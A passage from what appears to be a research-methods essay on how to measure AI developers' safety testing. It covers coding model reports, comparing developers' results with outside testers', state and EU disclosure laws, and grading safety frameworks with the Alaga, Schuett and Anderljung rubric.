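| Effort to draw out ability | Tools, repeated attempts, versions that refuse less | Versions without safeguards |
| Outside testers | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, British and American government institutes | None named |
| Timing of outside tests | Before public release but after wide internal use | No information |
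| Published result | "High" for biology and cyberattacks, below "High" for AI research | Scores, but no risk level |

OpenAI and xAI each cover four of the five risk areas on the institute's sheets, so counting areas alone would rate them equally. OpenAI has no entry for manipulation, and xAI has none for automated AI research. But they tested differently within the areas they covered. For cyberattacks, xAI ran two public benchmarks, while OpenAI used 15 simulated networks and attempts to break into widely used software, among other tests, and three outside organisations also ran their own.

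Meta, another weak-tie developer, would look much closer to OpenAI than to xAI. It tested a version of its Muse Spark model that it had trained without refusals, and it brought in Apollo Research, Irregular and several biosecurity groups. Its outside testers finished before Meta used the model widely inside the company, which is better timing than OpenAI's. The weak-tie average therefore depends heavily on which companies and releases the researcher includes.

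She would need to settle some rules before coding:

- **Blanks.** "Not reported" should have a code of its own, separate from "not done". She can then calculate the gap twice, treating blanks the way Mushkani's lower and upper bounds do.
- **Inherited tests.** Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro for details. The researcher has to decide whether tests on one model count for its successor.
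- **Shared tests.** The Frontier Model Forum co-funded and coordinated a laboratory trial of whether models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, help novices with biological work. She could credit Google DeepMind alone or every company that helped pay for it.
- **Who fills in the sheet.** In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, seven of the nine companies that also took part in 2024 prepared their own disclosures, while the index's team prepared them for Anthropic and Mistral. If some companies describe themselves and others don't, the comparison partly measures their effort on the form.

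Coding every flagship release also shows how a developer's testing changes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic ran no chemical tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.7, it used two chemistry experts. Software could help find the results, at least for benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that tracks 101,843 results for 5,816 models and flags missing documentation, but somebody would still have to pick out the tests that concern catastrophic risk.

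Reports tied to releases don't cover models that a company uses only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends separate, regular reports, for example every three months, partly because companies may use a model for research or to evaluate other models without that work leading to any particular release. Until such reports are public, a company that tests its internal models carefully but releases few of them will appear to do little testing.

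### Tests by outside bodies

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test frontier models, sometimes before release. Their results have the advantage of not coming from the company itself, but they measure what the model can do rather than how well its developer tested it.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the British institute's simulated cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. One is a 32-step attack. The other targets an industrial control system, which the model broke into in 3 out of 10 attempts, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports. Anthropic's model is therefore the most dangerous of those tested on this measure, but the result doesn't show whether Anthropic had already found the same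 abilities itself.

A low score is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic experimented with reducing Claude Opus 4.7's ability to carry out cyberattacks during training, according to the Future of Life Institute. A low score could come from such a precaution or from a weaker model. Scores also depend on how many tokens, the small units of text a model processes, the tester allows. The British institute caps the number, and success rates would be much higher without the cap. Its researchers warn against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability, Help Net Security reports.

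A better use of outside tests is to compare them with the developer's own. If $s_{outside}$ is the outside tester's result and $s_{own}$ is the developer's result on the same test, the difference

$G = s_{outside} - s_{own}$

shows how much ability the developer missed. A developer that reported 40% on a test where outsiders got 70% probably didn't try hard enough. Both must use the same version of the model, the same question format and similar budgets, or $G$ will measure those differences instead. In the virology example, o3's score fell from 59% to 44% in the harder format, so $G$ would be −15 points even though OpenAI's test had understated the model's progress.

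Few published results would allow this comparison. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private, and that outside testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results of pre-release tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have the final say on what their own system cards include about outside tests. The published results may therefore be the ones companies found least embarrassing.

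Some testers publish their own accounts. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. It found that the model beat all of SecureBio's human expert scores on tests of biological knowledge, while the results on longer tasks were strong but less conclusive. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest access it gave any outside tester was between two and three weeks, but SecureBio had eight days, so a researcher should code the length of access for each tester separately.

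Whether a company lets a government institute test its models could also be an outcome, since that is the developer's decision. In the Future of Life Institute's latest sheets, OpenAI and Anthropic name government testers, but Google DeepMind and Meta don't. Government testers have links to the safety community too. David Krueger, who sits on the Future of Life Institute's panel, was a founding research director of the British government's institute.

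### Records that laws create

New laws should reduce the number of blanks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else the company did to follow its framework. The Future of Life Institute lists matching provisions in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315.

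California's legislators adopted these rules partly because voluntary reports differed so much. The law includes their finding that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules and cases, reproduces that passage.

The required summaries cover several items on the coding sheet but don't have to describe elicitation. The EU's code of practice is stricter about the tests themselves. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation. They must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is already proven comparably safe or they can't find any after reasonable efforts. They give the full reports on their models to the EU's AI Office, but the code requires a public summary only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Outside researchers may therefore have the least access to these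 reports, which are the most detailed record.

Illinois will add annual audits from 1 January 2028. An outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer will get unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties under the law, including those concerning its safety framework. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

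These audits will be the first regular public evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. Their verdicts won't be comparable between companies, though, because a developer that promised little can comply more easily than one that promised a lot. If nearly every company passes, the verdicts also won't distinguish strong-tie from weak-tie developers, and the auditors' descriptions of what they inspected may be more useful.

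Legal duties also change the behaviour the researcher is trying to measure. Suppose strong-tie developers report five of the six items on a coding sheet and weak-tie developers report two. If a law then requires four of the items and the weak-tie developers do exactly what it requires, the gap falls from three items to one, even though the strong-tie developers' links to the safety community have the same effect as before. The researcher could count only what companies report beyond the legal minimum, or compare only releases from before the law. She should do this separately for each law, because some developers are too small for the state laws to cover and others haven't signed the EU code.

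### Repairing the existing ratings

Some questions about influence concern frameworks rather than tests, and for those a repaired rating could work well. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, offer a good starting point. Their rubric has seven criteria, which graders mark from A to F with the help of 21 indicators:

- *Effectiveness* asks whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Its criteria are credibility and robustness.
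- *Adherence* asks whether the company will follow it. Its criteria are feasibility, compliance and empowerment, which means that the staff responsible have enough resources and independence.
- *Assurance* asks whether outsiders can check. Its criteria are transparency and external scrutiny.

This separates how good a promise is from how likely the company is to keep it. The paper illustrates the rubric only with invented frameworks, so a researcher would have to grade real ones herself.

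Alaga and colleagues propose three ways to grade a framework. In a survey, independent experts, ideally more than 20, grade each criterion. In a Delphi study, the experts grade, discuss their reasons in a workshop and can then change their grades. In an audit, graders see confidential documents and interview staff. Audits suit the adherence criteria best because outsiders can rarely tell how many people a company has assigned to its framework or whether managers overrule them. But auditors know which company they are visiting, so only surveys and Delphi studies allow blind grading.

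Someone who won't grade the frameworks should prepare them for blind grading by replacing the names of companies and models, and company terms such as Anthropic's "AI Safety Level", with neutral ones. Expert graders may still recognise some texts, so the researcher can ask them afterwards to guess the company and check whether they graded more generously when they guessed right. She could also give the original texts to a random half of the graders. If the gap between strong-tie and weak-tie developers were 1.4 grade points with names and 1.1 without them, knowing the names would account for about 0.3 points of the gap.

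Graders from different backgrounds would help to detect a bias that doesn't depend on names. One group could come from the safety community and another from fields such as aviation safety or security auditing. Both would grade the same texts on the same criteria, so the subtraction used to test Freedom House for bias would leave only the difference in the two groups' favour $b$ towards strong-tie developers:

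$D_{community} - D_{outside} = b_{community} - b_{outside}$

The weakness is that the second group of graders may lack expertise. Alaga and colleagues think that grading credibility and robustness takes knowledge of AI safety, which is scarce. Graders without it might miss real differences between frameworks, and the smaller gap in their grades would then look like evidence that the first group was biased.

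The researcher should also publish how closely the graders agreed before any discussion. Agreement after a Delphi workshop can be misleading, since participants may follow the most prominent expert rather than the best argument. The researcher can still use the post-workshop grades as the final ones if the discussion corrected errors.

At least one indicator in the rubric is contaminated because it partly measures a framework's standing in the safety community. When judging credibility, graders may consider whether experts in AI safety or governance find the framework convincing. Without this indicator, graders could still judge credibility by the reasoning behind the framework and the empirical evidence for it. External review is worth keeping, with a note of who the reviewers were.

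Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, but suggest multiplying the three categories if someone needs one, so that a very low mark in any of them pulls the total down. Their example gives each category a weight. With $E$ for effectiveness, $A$ for adherence and $S$ for assurance, the total is

$(w_1E)(w_2A)(w_3S) = w_1w_2w_3 \times EAS$

The weights multiply every company's total by the same number, so they can't change the ranking. To make one category count more, the researcher would have to use the weights as exponents, as in $E^{w_1}A^{w_2}S^{w_3}$, but separate grades are more useful for an influence study.

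Promises and tests also need separate scores. The researcher could list each checkable promise in a framework, then look in the next model report for evidence that the company kept it. Stelling and colleagues warn that vague commitments often make such checks impossible. A company that kept all four of its checkable promises would score 100%, while one that kept 16 out of 20 would score 80%, even though it made and kept more promises. Publishing the number of checkable promises beside the percentage avoids rewarding vagueness.

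### Which measure for which question

| Question about influence | Best measure | Who can collect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did developers adopt the documents? | Yes-or-no coding of every dated framework | Any careful reader | Laws now require some of the text |
| How much do they test? | A coding sheet for every flagship release | Two trained coders per report | A blank may mean no test or no disclosure |
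| How well do they test? | Outside repeats of the same tests, and audits | Government institutes, specialist testers, auditors | Few cases, and companies influence what becomes public |

A high score on one of these questions can't stand in for the others. For a study that covers many developers, the amount of testing is probably the best place to start, because it is closer to practice than a framework is and researchers can collect the data without a company's permission. STREAM can add some information on quality, since outsiders can't judge a test that the developer hasn't described. But a full description doesn't show that the test would have found a dangerous ability. Someone would have to test the same model again to find that out, and too few such retests have been published so far to compare strong-tie and weak-tie developers as groups.
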